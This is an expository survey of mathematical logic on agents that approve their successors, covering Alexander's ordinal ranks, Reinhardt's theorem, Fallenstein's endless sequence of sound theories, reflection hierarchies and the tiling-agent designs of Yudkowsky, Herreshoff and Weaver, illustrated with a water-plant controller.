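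Some of these assumptions can be weakened. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) proves a version of the theorem for theories that contain PA, where each theory endorses only what the next one proves about notations. Each theory names a program that lists the programs the next theory proves to be notations, and states that the listed programs are notations. So a parent can't avoid the descent by trusting the child only about notations.

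The assumption about notations matters more, because the same paper shows that some endless chains exist if the theories are in the language of arithmetic alone, with no symbol for notations. It also shows that endorsement itself is possible. For any arrangement that a program can list and that contains no endless descent, Alexander constructs a family of true theories arranged that way. Each theory states that every theory below it is true and gives the exact code of every theory in the family, including its own. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) proves a parallel result about descent for theories that can make statements about sets of numbers.

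### Children that outrank their makers

The theorem limits which children a maker can totally endorse, but it doesn't stop the maker from building other children. Suppose a truthful agent knows its own code. It builds a child that knows everything it knows, and adds to the child's knowledge the maker's code and the fact that the maker is truthful. Both additions are true, so the child is truthful too. The child totally endorses its maker, so by the theorem the child has the higher rank. The child could build its own child in the same way, and the ranks would keep rising forever.

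But no maker in this line knows that its child is truthful. The child knows everything its maker knows, so a maker that knew its child was truthful would also know that it was truthful itself. It would then totally endorse itself, so its rank would have to be higher than its own rank, which is impossible. A human logician who was confident in the first agent could still see that all its descendants are truthful.

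The theorem requires ranks to fall from each parent to its child but allows them to rise from one sibling to the next, so a maker can also keep improving on its earlier children while totally endorsing every one of them. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* describes a hypothetical master agent that designs better and better agents forever, intentionally keeping each of them below its own level. A master of rank ω·ω, for instance, might build children with ranks ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. Each child outranks all the earlier ones, and none reaches ω·ω. This would be impossible if whole numbers measured intelligence, because ever higher scores would eventually pass the master's score.

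### An agent that copies itself

Alexander accepts that an agent can print a copy of itself if it knows its own code. The copy could do the same, and the line could continue forever with no loss of rank. But the agent can't also know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that a truthful machine with basic abilities in logic and arithmetic can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

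*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose a truthful agent knows the axioms of PA, knows that everything it knows is true, and knows that the program E lists exactly what the agent knows. Gödel's method produces a sentence D equivalent to "E never lists D". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose D is false. Then E lists D.
2. E lists only what I know, so I know D.
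3. Everything I know is true, so D is true, which contradicts the supposition.
4. Therefore, D is true.

The agent knows every premise of this argument, so it also knows the conclusion, D. But E lists everything the agent knows, so E lists D, and D is false. The agent therefore knows something false, which contradicts the assumption that it is truthful.

Alexander's theorem gives another proof that an agent can't totally endorse itself, since its rank would have to be higher than itself. This proof requires the agent to know the rule about notations, but uses no arithmetic and no self-referential sentence.

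Reinhardt's theorem is closely related to Löb's, which implies that no consistent theory containing PA can prove "if □A, then A" for every sentence A. Reinhardt's theorem still allows an agent to know "if I know A, then A" for every sentence A, as long as the agent hasn't connected the words "I know" to a particular program. Alexander constructs a truthful agent that does this. Once an agent learns which program lists its knowledge, it can translate "I know" into arithmetic, and the argument about D applies.

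Alexander also constructs a truthful agent that knows its own code but doesn't know that it is truthful. *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) describes the choice between these two kinds of self-knowledge. An agent that knows it is truthful can even know that it is a machine, as long as it doesn't know which one. Reinhardt conjectured this, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.

### Chance, cost and learning

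A maker might try to avoid knowing its child's code by leaving the choice of child to chance. Suppose it has ten designs for a new controller at the water plant, picks one at random, and switches it on without checking which one it is. Alexander replies that if the maker knows the chosen design will be truthful, it must know that all ten are, because any of them could be chosen. By the theorem, all ten have lower ranks than the maker, so the chosen one does too.

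Having an automatic process write the code, without the maker ever reading it, doesn't help either. If the process is deterministic and the maker knows how it works, the maker already has a program for the child, one that runs the process and then runs whatever it produces.

Alexander's reply about drawing lots assumes that the maker knows before the draw that the child will be truthful. Suppose instead that the maker learns this only afterwards, when a reliable inspector examines the winner and reports only that it is truthful. The other nine designs may be faulty. The maker then knows that its child is truthful, but doesn't know the child's code because it can't tell which design won. The theorem doesn't apply, but the maker has relied on outside help.

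The five steps of the proof are the same even if the child is far too complex for its parent to simulate, because the parent only has to write a program that simulates the child, not run it. The parent can write a general program that takes any agent's code and simulates that agent listing notations forever, and then paste in the child's code, which is only text editing. Alexander compares this to functional programming languages such as Haskell, in which programmers can combine functions without executing them.

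So a child may solve practical problems much better than its parent and still have a lower rank. Alexander compares such families to a game that Kirby and Paris described alongside their result on Goodstein sequences. A player cuts the heads off a hydra, which grows more heads in response. The hydra seems to be winning, but it always dies eventually if the player keeps cutting.

The objection about learning is harder to answer. A child can keep learning after its parent builds it. If a reliable mathematician tells the child that a certain program is a notation for a very large ordinal, the child's rank may rise above its parent's. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* argues in reply that the child will have made only finitely many observations at any moment, so someone could tell them to the parent, which would then outrank the child again.

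This reply works for one parent and one child, but it doesn't establish the corollary. A chain is guaranteed to end only if the ranks keep falling, and an agent that learns can gain rank after it is built and before it builds a child. Suppose the mathematician tells each new agent about a larger ordinal than any before. Each agent can then start below its maker's rank, rise above that rank, and build the next agent, so the chain can continue forever. If someone kept telling the first agent everything its descendants had learned, it would outrank them all at every stage. But its own rank would keep rising too, so there would never be a single infinite sequence of falling ranks.

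The corollary therefore applies to agents that learn nothing from outside that could raise their ranks. Thinking longer doesn't raise an agent's rank, because its knowledge already includes everything it would ever conclude on its own.

### Two makers with secrets

Alexander recognises one way around the theorem that works even without new information from outside. Two agents can build a child together, each writing part of the code and keeping that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, they can both know that the child is truthful. But neither knows the child's whole code, so neither totally endorses it, and the child may outrank them both.

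Alexander doesn't construct such a child, but one could arise this way. Suppose one maker knows that a program S is a notation. The other knows that if S is a notation, then so is Q, which stands for a much larger ordinal. Neither maker knows that Q is a notation, but a child that knows what both of them know can work it out.

The secrecy is essential. If the makers later showed each other their code, each would know the full code of a child it already knew to be truthful, so by the theorem each maker's rank would be above the child's. The child's rank would stay the same, and the makers' ranks would rise because of what they had learned.

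This exception reminded Alexander of a principle in biology that no line of organisms can continue forever if each one is the only parent of the next. Later writers named it the Knight-Darwin Law, after Charles Darwin and the botanist Andrew Knight. Even plants that normally fertilise themselves sometimes cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. Alexander's version for artificial agents assumes that an agent working alone always knows the code of what it builds. Under this assumption, an infinite line of truthful agents must include some with more than one maker if each agent knows that the next is truthful.

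Alexander also sets a limit on this exception. Suppose one agent, the grandparent, built both makers by itself and totally endorses them. It knows their code, so it can work out what each will contribute to the child and put the two parts together. It also knows that the makers are truthful and that they know the child is truthful, so it knows that the child is truthful too. The grandparent therefore totally endorses the child and outranks it. So an agent can't get around the theorem by building two assistants that keep secrets from each other, even though their child may outrank both of them.

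Alexander suggests that, more broadly, there may be no infinite chain in which each agent is the only grandparent of the next. The same reasoning extends to more distant descendants. If a single agent founded a population that received nothing from outside, the founder could in principle work out the code of every descendant. It would outrank every descendant it knew to be truthful, however often the lines of descent had crossed. This alone doesn't force every line to end, because ranks could rise and fall indefinitely below the founder's. A population with several independent founders has no common ancestor to limit its members' ranks, and Alexander leaves open how high those ranks could rise.

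## Which kinds of endorsement can be repeated forever

Whether a kind of endorsement can be repeated forever depends on how much each theory proves about the next and how complicated the sequence of theories is. In the tower T, T+1, T+2 and so on, every chain of verified successors ends, as does every chain of total endorsement. Some other chains never end, including one of sound theories in which each proves that the next is consistent.

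Gödel's second theorem does rule out circles of endorsement. Suppose T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, T₁ proves that T₂ is consistent, and T₂ proves that T₀ is consistent. Consistency is a universal claim, and the universal theorems of a consistent theory are true. T₀ can therefore prove that T₂ is consistent, and then that T₀ itself is consistent. This argument depends on returning to T₀, so it doesn't rule out an endless sequence of distinct theories.

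### Levels of truth

Logicians classify sentences of arithmetic by how often they alternate between "for every" and "for some" before a condition that a finite calculation can check. Π marks sentences that begin with "for every", Σ marks those that begin with "for some", and the subscript is the number of alternating blocks of these phrases.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Π₁ | At every step, the overflow valve is shut. |
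| Σ₁ | At some step, the overflow valve opens. |
| Π₂ | For every number the operator enters, the program stops at some step. |
| Σ₂ | From some step on, the pump is off at every step. |
| Π₃ | For every number the operator enters, there is a step from which the pump is off at every later step. |

A theory is sound for a class of sentences if every theorem in that class is true. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, call a theory n-consistent if no true Πₙ sentence contradicts it. This is equivalent to being sound for Σₙ sentences, and also to being sound for Πₙ₊₁ sentences.

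The case n = 1 shows why. Suppose a theory proves the false Σ₁ sentence "the pump stops at some step". Then the true Π₁ sentence "the pump runs at every step" contradicts the theory, so the theory isn't 1-consistent. Now suppose a theory proves the false Π₂ sentence "the program stops for every number the operator enters", when the program runs forever on 7. That theory also proves the false Σ₁ sentence "the program stops on 7", so it isn't 1-consistent either.

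Plain consistency therefore guarantees the truth of Π₁ theorems, 1-consistency extends the guarantee to Σ₁ and Π₂ theorems, and 2-consistency to Σ₂ and Π₃ theorems. PA plus the axiom "PA proves some false existential claim" is 1-consistent but not 2-consistent, because the axiom is a false Σ₂ sentence. It asserts that there is a proof in PA of an existential claim that fails for every number.

### An endless sequence of sound theories

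Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound theories at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for almost all of mathematics. Fallenstein's paper *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines Tₙ, for each number n, as PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

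T₀ refers to T₁, which refers to T₂, and so on without end, but Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences can define all the theories at once. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* gives a proof, due mainly to Will Sawin, that such a definition has only one solution. Suppose two sequences satisfy it. If PA proved that the two sequences have the same theorems, every theory in them would prove this too, because they all contain PA. Each theory's axioms about one sequence would then imply the matching axioms about the other, so the sequences would have the same theorems. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the two sequences have the same theorems.

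The condition about ZFC is essential. If each Tₙ were just PA plus "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", the only solution would be a sequence of inconsistent theories. Such a sequence satisfies the definition because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the next one is consistent.

With the condition in place, each theory proves that the next is consistent, provided that ZFC is consistent. For example, PA proves by calculation that the number 5 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and the axiom of T₅ then implies that T₆ is consistent. The same argument works for every other number.

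To see why T₀ is itself consistent, imagine that ZFC did contain a contradiction and that the first number to code one was 1,000. PA could check this, so the axiom of T₁₀₀₀ would add nothing and T₁₀₀₀ would prove the same theorems as PA. T₉₉₉ would be PA plus "PA is consistent", T₉₉₈ would be PA plus the consistency of T₉₉₉, and so on up to T₀. The sequence would be an ordinary descent of 1,000 steps. Fallenstein's proof uses this imaginary countdown:

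1. ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. In that case T₀ stands some finite number of steps above PA, and ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent.
2. So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
3. Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. Then ZFC proves this, by checking the contradiction.
4. ZFC therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

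So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ and all the later theories are too. If T₁ contained a contradiction, T₀ could prove T₁ inconsistent by exhibiting it. But T₀ also proves T₁ consistent, so T₀ would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to T₁ and T₂, and to each later pair.

All the theories are also sound. The only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if a certain condition holds, and this is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

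A reader who doubts ZFC can replace it in the definition with T₀ itself. Fallenstein shows that the resulting theories are consistent if PA, PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on for every finite number of steps, are all consistent.

### What agents can do with this sequence

Suppose the agent at the water plant uses T₀ and wants to build a successor that uses T₁. The agent's goal is to never let the chlorine level exceed a limit. It has to prove that if T₁ proves an action safe, then the action is safe.

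Here, an action is safe if the chlorine is within the limit at every later step, which is a universal claim. A consistent theory that contains PA proves no false universal claims. T₀ can prove this fact and that T₁ is consistent, so it can prove that every action T₁ proves safe is safe. The agent using T₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve a successor that uses T₂ in the same way, and so on forever.

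The argument works for any goal of the form "X never happens", as long as one can compute whether X has happened by a given time. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". This goal qualifies if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen in it before any given time.

The argument fails for the goal "the valve closes at some point". T₁ could be consistent and still wrongly prove that the valve would close, because at every step the valve might still close later, so no calculation would expose the mistake. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* connects this limitation with the procrastination paradox, in which agents can leave a task to their successors forever. A deadline removes this particular difficulty, since a calculation can check whether the valve closes within, for example, the first million steps.

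T₀ can't prove that PA's Σ₁ theorems are true, a property called 1-consistency. Its one additional axiom is a true Π₁ sentence, and a general result that Łełyk and Walsh cite implies that adding true Π₁ sentences to PA never yields a proof of PA's 1-consistency. By contrast, PA+1, one step up the tower, contains the assumption that all of PA's theorems are true. PA+1 can also prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and T₀ cannot, because that statement implies PA's 1-consistency. So T₀, which starts an endless chain, is in this respect weaker than PA+1, whose chain in the tower ends after one step.

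### Strength along the sequence

Each theory is strictly weaker than the one before it. The additional axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π₁ sentence, and Tₙ proves that the Π₁ theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, so Tₙ proves this axiom too. Tₙ therefore contains Tₙ₊₁, and T₀ contains all the later theories. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ can't prove.

Although T₀ already contains every later theory, an agent that uses T₀ has a good reason to give its successor T₁. It can approve a successor that uses T₁, but not one that uses T₀. Agents can't be required to use the strongest sound theory, because there isn't one. For example, adding "T₀ is consistent" to T₀ gives a stronger theory.

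If an ordinal measures the strength of a theory, the repeated loss does not add up to a serious one. A theory's ordinal is at least as large as that of any theory it contains, so the ordinals never rise along the sequence. They can't fall infinitely often, so from some point on they are all equal. Fallenstein concludes that an agent far enough along the sequence can start an endless chain whose members all have similar mathematical strength.

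Fallenstein also conjectured that every Tₙ has the same ordinal as PA, ε₀, but hadn't had time to check. Whether this is true depends on how the ordinal is defined, and *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) compares two definitions. The most common one is based on which orderings a theory can prove to be well-founded, and adding true sentences of arithmetic to the theory doesn't change this ordinal. The conjecture is correct under this definition, because each Tₙ is PA plus one true sentence of arithmetic. The other definition is more sensitive to Π₁ theorems and assigns ε₀ to PA but ε₀·2 to PA plus "PA is consistent", so this ordinal can drop when the first doesn't. Even so, only finitely many steps of the sequence can lower it.

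### Seeing the whole descent

Logicians had found endless descending sequences of this kind long before the workshop. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could generate an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently answered yes. They also showed that PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

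The restriction follows from Löb's theorem by a short argument. Suppose PA did prove that every Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent, and let A be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves A. Every theory in the sequence contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
3. So every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, which is what A says.

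These steps can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if □A, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, and since PA is sound, all the theories are inconsistent.

In Fallenstein's sequence, PA can verify each link individually by checking that one more number doesn't code a contradiction in ZFC. A proof in advance that every link will hold would have to show that no number codes such a contradiction. So people who accept that ZFC is consistent can conclude that the chain of agents never ends, but they can't prove this in PA.

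### Trusting everything the next theory proves

An agent could approve successors for any goal, including "the valve closes at some point", if its theory proved that all the next theory's theorems are true. *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (Visser, 1988) studies endless sequences in which each theory proves this about the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents contains another such sequence. The theories in these sequences are consistent, but they prove false sentences.

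Łełyk and Walsh give a version of Visser's construction that resembles Fallenstein's. Each theory Tₙ contains basic arithmetic. If no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), Tₙ also contains the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves B, then B" for every sentence B. The theories are again consistent by the countdown argument.

But every theory in this sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. This too follows from Löb's theorem, and it is easiest to see when the basic arithmetic is PA. Let A be the sentence "every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves A. Then T₀, which contains PA, proves that T₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ also contains the axiom that T₁ is right about this, so T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The same holds for T₁, T₂ and all the rest, so A is true. (If ZF were inconsistent, every theory could prove it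 by checking the contradiction, so A would be true in that case too.) This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A.

These theories all prove "ZF is inconsistent", which is a Σ₁ sentence, so if ZF is consistent, none of them is 1-consistent. The theories in Fallenstein's sequence avoid this error because the soundness they prove for one another covers only Π₁ theorems.

Agents in this chain could therefore make the same mistake about a pump as an agent whose theory falsely implies that PA is inconsistent. Visser writes that descending hierarchies "rest on presumption" and calls their theories "thoroughly ungrounded". These hierarchies resemble Fallenstein's line of mathematicians with no beginning, each of whom believes a theorem because the one before vouched for it. In Visser's sequence, each theory's claim that ZF is inconsistent likewise rests on the next theory's,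 and none of them supplies an actual contradiction.

### Where the endless sequences stop

The properties 1-consistency, 2-consistency and so on lie between consistency and full soundness in strength. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh show that if a program can list the theories, 1-consistency can be passed down forever but 2-consistency can't.

Their sequence for 1-consistency is another countdown. It starts from a weak fragment of PA called elementary arithmetic. The nth theory adds the axiom that there is a number p with two properties. First, p codes a proof of a false Σ₁ sentence in a certain stronger fragment of PA. Second, adding a statement of 1-consistency to elementary arithmetic p − n times in succession yields a theory that is still 1-consistent.

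The first part is false, because everything PA proves about numbers is true. But the theory can't refute it. The theory can only check particular numbers, and checking all the numbers up to n proves that p is larger than n. So p − n is at least 1, and the countdown has at least one step left. With this step, the theory proves that the next theory, which has p − (n + 1) in place of p − n, is 1-consistent.

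All of these theories are 1-consistent despite the false axiom, for much the same reason that PA is 1-consistent when extended with the axiom "PA proves some false existential claim". Agents could therefore use them to approve each other's conclusions about whether a valve will eventually close, but the agents would also believe a false Σ₂ sentence.

For 2-consistency, no program can list an endless sequence of this kind if the first theory is 2-consistent. To prove this, let D be the sentence "some program lists theories containing PA, the first of which is 2-consistent, and each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent". We now reason in the theory PA + D.

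1. Take a program of the kind that D describes, with the list T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Leaving out T₀ gives a program that lists T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on.
2. Each theory on the shorter list proves that the next is 2-consistent. This is a true Π₂ sentence: for every place on the list, there is a proof.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so no true Π₂ sentence contradicts it. Adding the sentence from step 2 to T₀ therefore gives a consistent theory.
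4. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. So the theory from step 3 proves that the shorter list meets every condition in D, and hence proves D.
5. That theory contains PA and proves D, and it is consistent. So PA + D is consistent.

PA + D proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore proves that D is false, and no such program exists.

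Step 3 fails for 1-consistency. If T₀ is only 1-consistent, a true Π₂ sentence may contradict it, so the proof can't add the fact that the rest of the list keeps descending.

This result applies to real agents if they are programs in a closed, computable environment and each builds the next, because a program can then list the whole chain. It can run the first agent until it builds its successor, read the successor's code, and repeat. So the agents in an endless chain can't all have 2-consistent theories and each prove that its successor's theory is 2-consistent. They also can't all have sound theories and each prove that its successor's theory is sound, because every sound theory is 2-consistent. An endless chain of either kind would need information from outside the environment that no program could generate.

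### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether sequences that no program can list might do better. One candidate is a sequence that a program can produce only if it may revise each answer a finite number of times. Walsh listed this case as an open problem in 2021. Łełyk and Walsh found in December 2025 that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence.

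One way to describe a sequence of theories is to specify, for every n and every sentence, whether the sentence is an axiom of Tₙ. A program that revises its answers can do this for some endless sequences of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. The other way is to specify, for every n, one program that lists the axioms of Tₙ. A program that revises its answers can't do this for any such sequence, although more complicated descriptions can. The same pattern holds at every higher level of consistency, with more complicated descriptions at each level.

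In these positive results, each theory identifies its successor by a description, such as "the theory in place n + 1", and proves that whatever fits the description is 2-consistent. The theory may be unable to prove which program fits. Łełyk and Walsh also consider theories that refer directly to the code of the next theory, as Alexander's agents do. They again rule out descriptions that a revising program could settle, provided each theory can at least prove that something occupies the next place.

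A still stronger endorsement is a proof that all of the next theory's Π¹₁ theorems are true. A Π¹₁ sentence makes an arithmetical claim about every set of natural numbers, such as "no set codes an endless descent in this ordering". *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* shows that this endorsement cannot be repeated forever, however complicated the sequence, among theories that contain ACA₀ and whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true. ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to PA without proving anything new about numbers alone.

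The proof follows the same five steps, but it uses a set of numbers that codes the theories instead of a program that lists them. Every sequence of theories has such a set, even if no program can list the sequence. If the Π¹₁ theorems of T₀ are true, T₀ can't disprove the true statement that some set codes the rest of the sequence.

The table collects these results. In its second-last row, "all its theorems" means all its theorems in the language of arithmetic.

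| What each theory proves about the next | Sequences | Can it go on forever? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | A program lists them | Yes, even if all the theories are sound |
| It is consistent, and PA proves that every step works | A program lists them | Not if the theories are consistent |
| It is 1-consistent | A program lists them | Yes, with theories that are 1-consistent |
| It is 2-consistent | A program lists them | Not if the theories are 2-consistent |
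| It is 2-consistent | No program lists them | Yes, under some descriptions |
| It is 2-consistent | No program lists them | Yes, under some descriptions |
| Its Π¹₁ theorems are true | Any | Not if their Π¹₁ theorems are true |

### Why Alexander's chains must end

Fallenstein's endless chain is compatible with Alexander's result that his chains always end. The difference lies in the sentence "this program is an ordinal notation", which amounts to the claim that no infinite sequence of programs starts with this one and has each program print the next. A set of numbers can code an infinite sequence of programs, so the sentence is Π¹₁.

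A parent that totally endorses its child knows that all the child's conclusions are true, including those about notations, so total endorsement belongs in the last row of the table. Trusting the child only about notations wouldn't help, because the logician Stephen Kleene showed how to turn any Π¹₁ sentence into an equivalent claim that some program is a notation. In Fallenstein's sequence, each theory guarantees only that the Π₁ theorems of the next are true, so an agent that uses T₀ doesn't totally endorse a successor that uses T₁.

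The two impossibility theorems also use nearly the same measure of agents. Alexander's rank is the smallest ordinal above all those whose notations an agent recognises. Pakhomov and Walsh define a theory's rank under Π¹₁ endorsement as the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the theories it endorses, so a theory that endorses no other has rank 0. They prove that, for theories somewhat stronger than ACA₀, this rank equals the usual ordinal measure of what the theory can prove well-founded. So the ordinals that an agent can recognise show that its chains must end and, for these theories, also determine which ranks it can pass on, since a theory can endorse others of every smaller rank.

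Nobody has found an endless descent among theories that mathematicians use for other purposes, even when each theory only has to prove the next one consistent. Walsh notes that all the known endless descents depend on self-reference or similar devices, and that the theories which arise naturally in mathematics seem to form a well-founded order of strength. Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann report that people have called the orderliness of natural theories "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". Nobody can yet prove that it always holds, partly because "natural" has no precise definition.

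An agent that chose only familiar theories for its successors would therefore probably run out of theories. Fallenstein's artificial theories avoid this problem, and being artificial doesn't make them dangerous for the water plant. If ZFC is consistent, the one axiom that each theory adds to PA is true, and an agent that relies on it will never wrongly prove that the chlorine stays below the limit.

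## Agents that approve successors as strong as themselves

In Fallenstein's endless chain, each agent gives its successor a slightly weaker theory than its own. Several other designs let every agent use the same theory. By Löb's theorem, a parent in such a chain can't prove that everything its successor proves is true, so it has to prove a weaker claim. The designs differ in what they give up.

### Counting down from an unknown number

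Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents describes a design called parametric polymorphism, which was Fallenstein's idea. Its theory, which we can call T(κ), is PA with one new symbol, κ (kappa). The symbol stands for a natural number, but the theory doesn't settle which one. For every sentence A, T(κ) has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and T(κ) proves A, then A holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

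In effect, κ counts the steps of trust that remain. For example, suppose an agent learns that T(κ) proves that the chlorine at the water plant will stay within the limit for κ steps. If κ is greater than 0, the agent can conclude that the chlorine will stay within the limit for κ − 1 steps.

This is enough to approve a successor. Suppose each agent runs the plant for one step and then hands it over to the next. An agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T(κ) that the action will keep the chlorine within the limit for κ steps, starting with the current one. Otherwise it permanently shuts off the chlorine supply, which is also safe. A parent that wants to hand over to a successor of the same kind can reason as follows.

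1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, because the requirement covers no steps.
2. If κ > 0, the parent can calculate that the chlorine will stay within the limit during the current step.
3. The successor will either shut off the supply or act on a proof in T(κ) that the chlorine will stay within the limit for κ steps from the next step on.
4. By the axiom, such a proof guarantees κ − 1 steps from the next step on.
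5. The current step and the κ − 1 steps after it make κ steps, which is what the parent's own rule requires.

We can check from outside that this reasoning is safe. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so everything T(κ) proves is true. If κ is 1, the new axioms state that the theorems of T(κ) hold when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The same argument then works for 2, 3 and every later number. So when the first agent proves that the chlorine will stay within the limit for κ steps, this is true for any number of steps, and the chlorine never exceeds the limit.

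The agent can't draw this conclusion, because it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. Its designers can't fix this by adding κ > 0 as an axiom. If the enlarged theory had the same kind of axioms about its own proofs, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. T(κ) also proves nothing about ordinary arithmetic that PA doesn't prove. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof, the axioms that T(κ) adds to PA become trivial, which leaves a proof from PA's axioms alone.

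Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider this method only a partial solution to the underlying puzzles. It is an odd way for an agent to trust itself, because κ corresponds to nothing at the plant. As far as the agent knows, κ could be 3, and its proof would then cover only the next three steps.

Model polymorphism is a related technique that counts universes of sets instead of steps. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) assume that there is a large cardinal, an infinite size so great that the sets below it form a smaller universe in which the usual axioms of set theory hold. Any sentence a successor proves from those axioms is true in the smaller universe. If the sentence means the same thing inside and outside that universe, it is also true outside.

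This works only once, because the smaller universe may contain no large cardinal for the successor to use in turn. Model polymorphism therefore assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. This is a strong assumption, since ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that even one such cardinal exists. Roughly, the technique requires each agent's proofs to work however many universes remain, and the parent applies its successor's proofs with one universe fewer. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in a theorem prover.

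### Four puzzles about trust

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) takes a different approach. It starts from four situations in which an agent seems entitled to act but can't. Suppose the agent may open a valve once it has proved A, the sentence "opening the valve is safe".

- An assistant that uses the same theory reports that it has proved A. Like Fallenstein's AI with the theorem prover, the agent can't infer A from this report.
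- The agent proves that a proof of A exists, but the proof is astronomically long and the agent could never write it out.
- A is a claim about every number n. The agent proves that its theory proves each case, but it can't prove the general claim. PA is in this position with Goodstein's theorem.
- The agent proves "A is true or A is provable", but doesn't know which.

Letting the agent open the valve if it proves either A or "A is provable" solves the first two puzzles but doesn't help with the other two. We also can't design a consistent theory that always passes from "each case is provable" to the general claim. Any theory that contains PA can prove that, for every number, it proves that the number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction. If the number doesn't encode one, a calculation shows this. If it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. A theory that could pass from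 there to the general claim would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

The agent cannot ignore the words "PA proves" wherever they occur, because this can turn a theorem of PA into a false sentence. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1", which would become "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

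### Assertible sentences

Weaver's solution adds a predicate to the theory, "is assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The theory has an axiom that if A, then A is assertible, but it doesn't have the converse, that if A is assertible, then A. Weaver leaves out the converse because assuming it would mean assuming that every justification is sound at once, including justifications that use the converse itself.

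Other axioms let the predicate pass through logical connectives. For instance, if A(n) is assertible for each number n, then it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n. The theory doesn't assume "B or not B" when B is about assertibility.

These restrictions let the theory handle a version of the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts L, so L is false. The argument stops there because the theory lacks the converse of that axiom. With the converse, L would be true if it were assertible, so since L is false, it would not be assertible. But then L would also be true, which is a contradiction.

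The theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver gives it an axiom which states that all its other axioms are assertible. This additional axiom is assertible too, because the theory contains it and whatever holds is assertible. The theory can then prove that every line of a proof is assertible, including the last, because B is assertible whenever A and "if A, then B" are. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory proves only "if A is provable, then A is assertible" and can't infer A from "A is assertible".

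The agent needs a matching rule for action, under which proving that A is assertible permits whatever proving A permits. This resolves all four puzzles. In the third puzzle, each case is provable and therefore assertible, so the general claim is assertible. In the fourth, A is assertible whether it is true or merely provable.

Weaver shows that this rule is safe if the theory we added the predicate to is sound: the enlarged theory then never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. Consistency alone isn't enough, because if we start with PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that it proves 0 = 1, and hence that 0 = 1 is assertible.

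### A chain with impossible numbers

The four puzzles concern an agent that decides on one action at a time, but a parent that hands over control has to approve every action its successor might take. Weaver notes that we can avoid this requirement by allowing the successor only to prove theorems, or by letting an agent rewrite only certain parts of its own code. For successors that act on their own, Weaver proposes a chain based on repeated assertibility.

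The goal G is twice assertible if it is assertible that G is assertible, and so on for larger numbers. The first agent may act only if it proves that its action makes G κ₁ times assertible. The second agent follows the same rule with κ₂, and the third with κ₃. The theory contains the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent can then approve the second.

1. The second agent acts only if the theory proves that its action makes G κ₂ times assertible.
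2. All the theory's theorems are assertible, so it is assertible that the second agent's action makes G κ₂ times assertible.
3. The second agent will take some action, and this too is assertible.
4. So it is assertible that G is κ₂ times assertible, which makes G κ₁ times assertible.

The second agent can approve the third in the same way, and the chain never ends. All the agents use the same theory.

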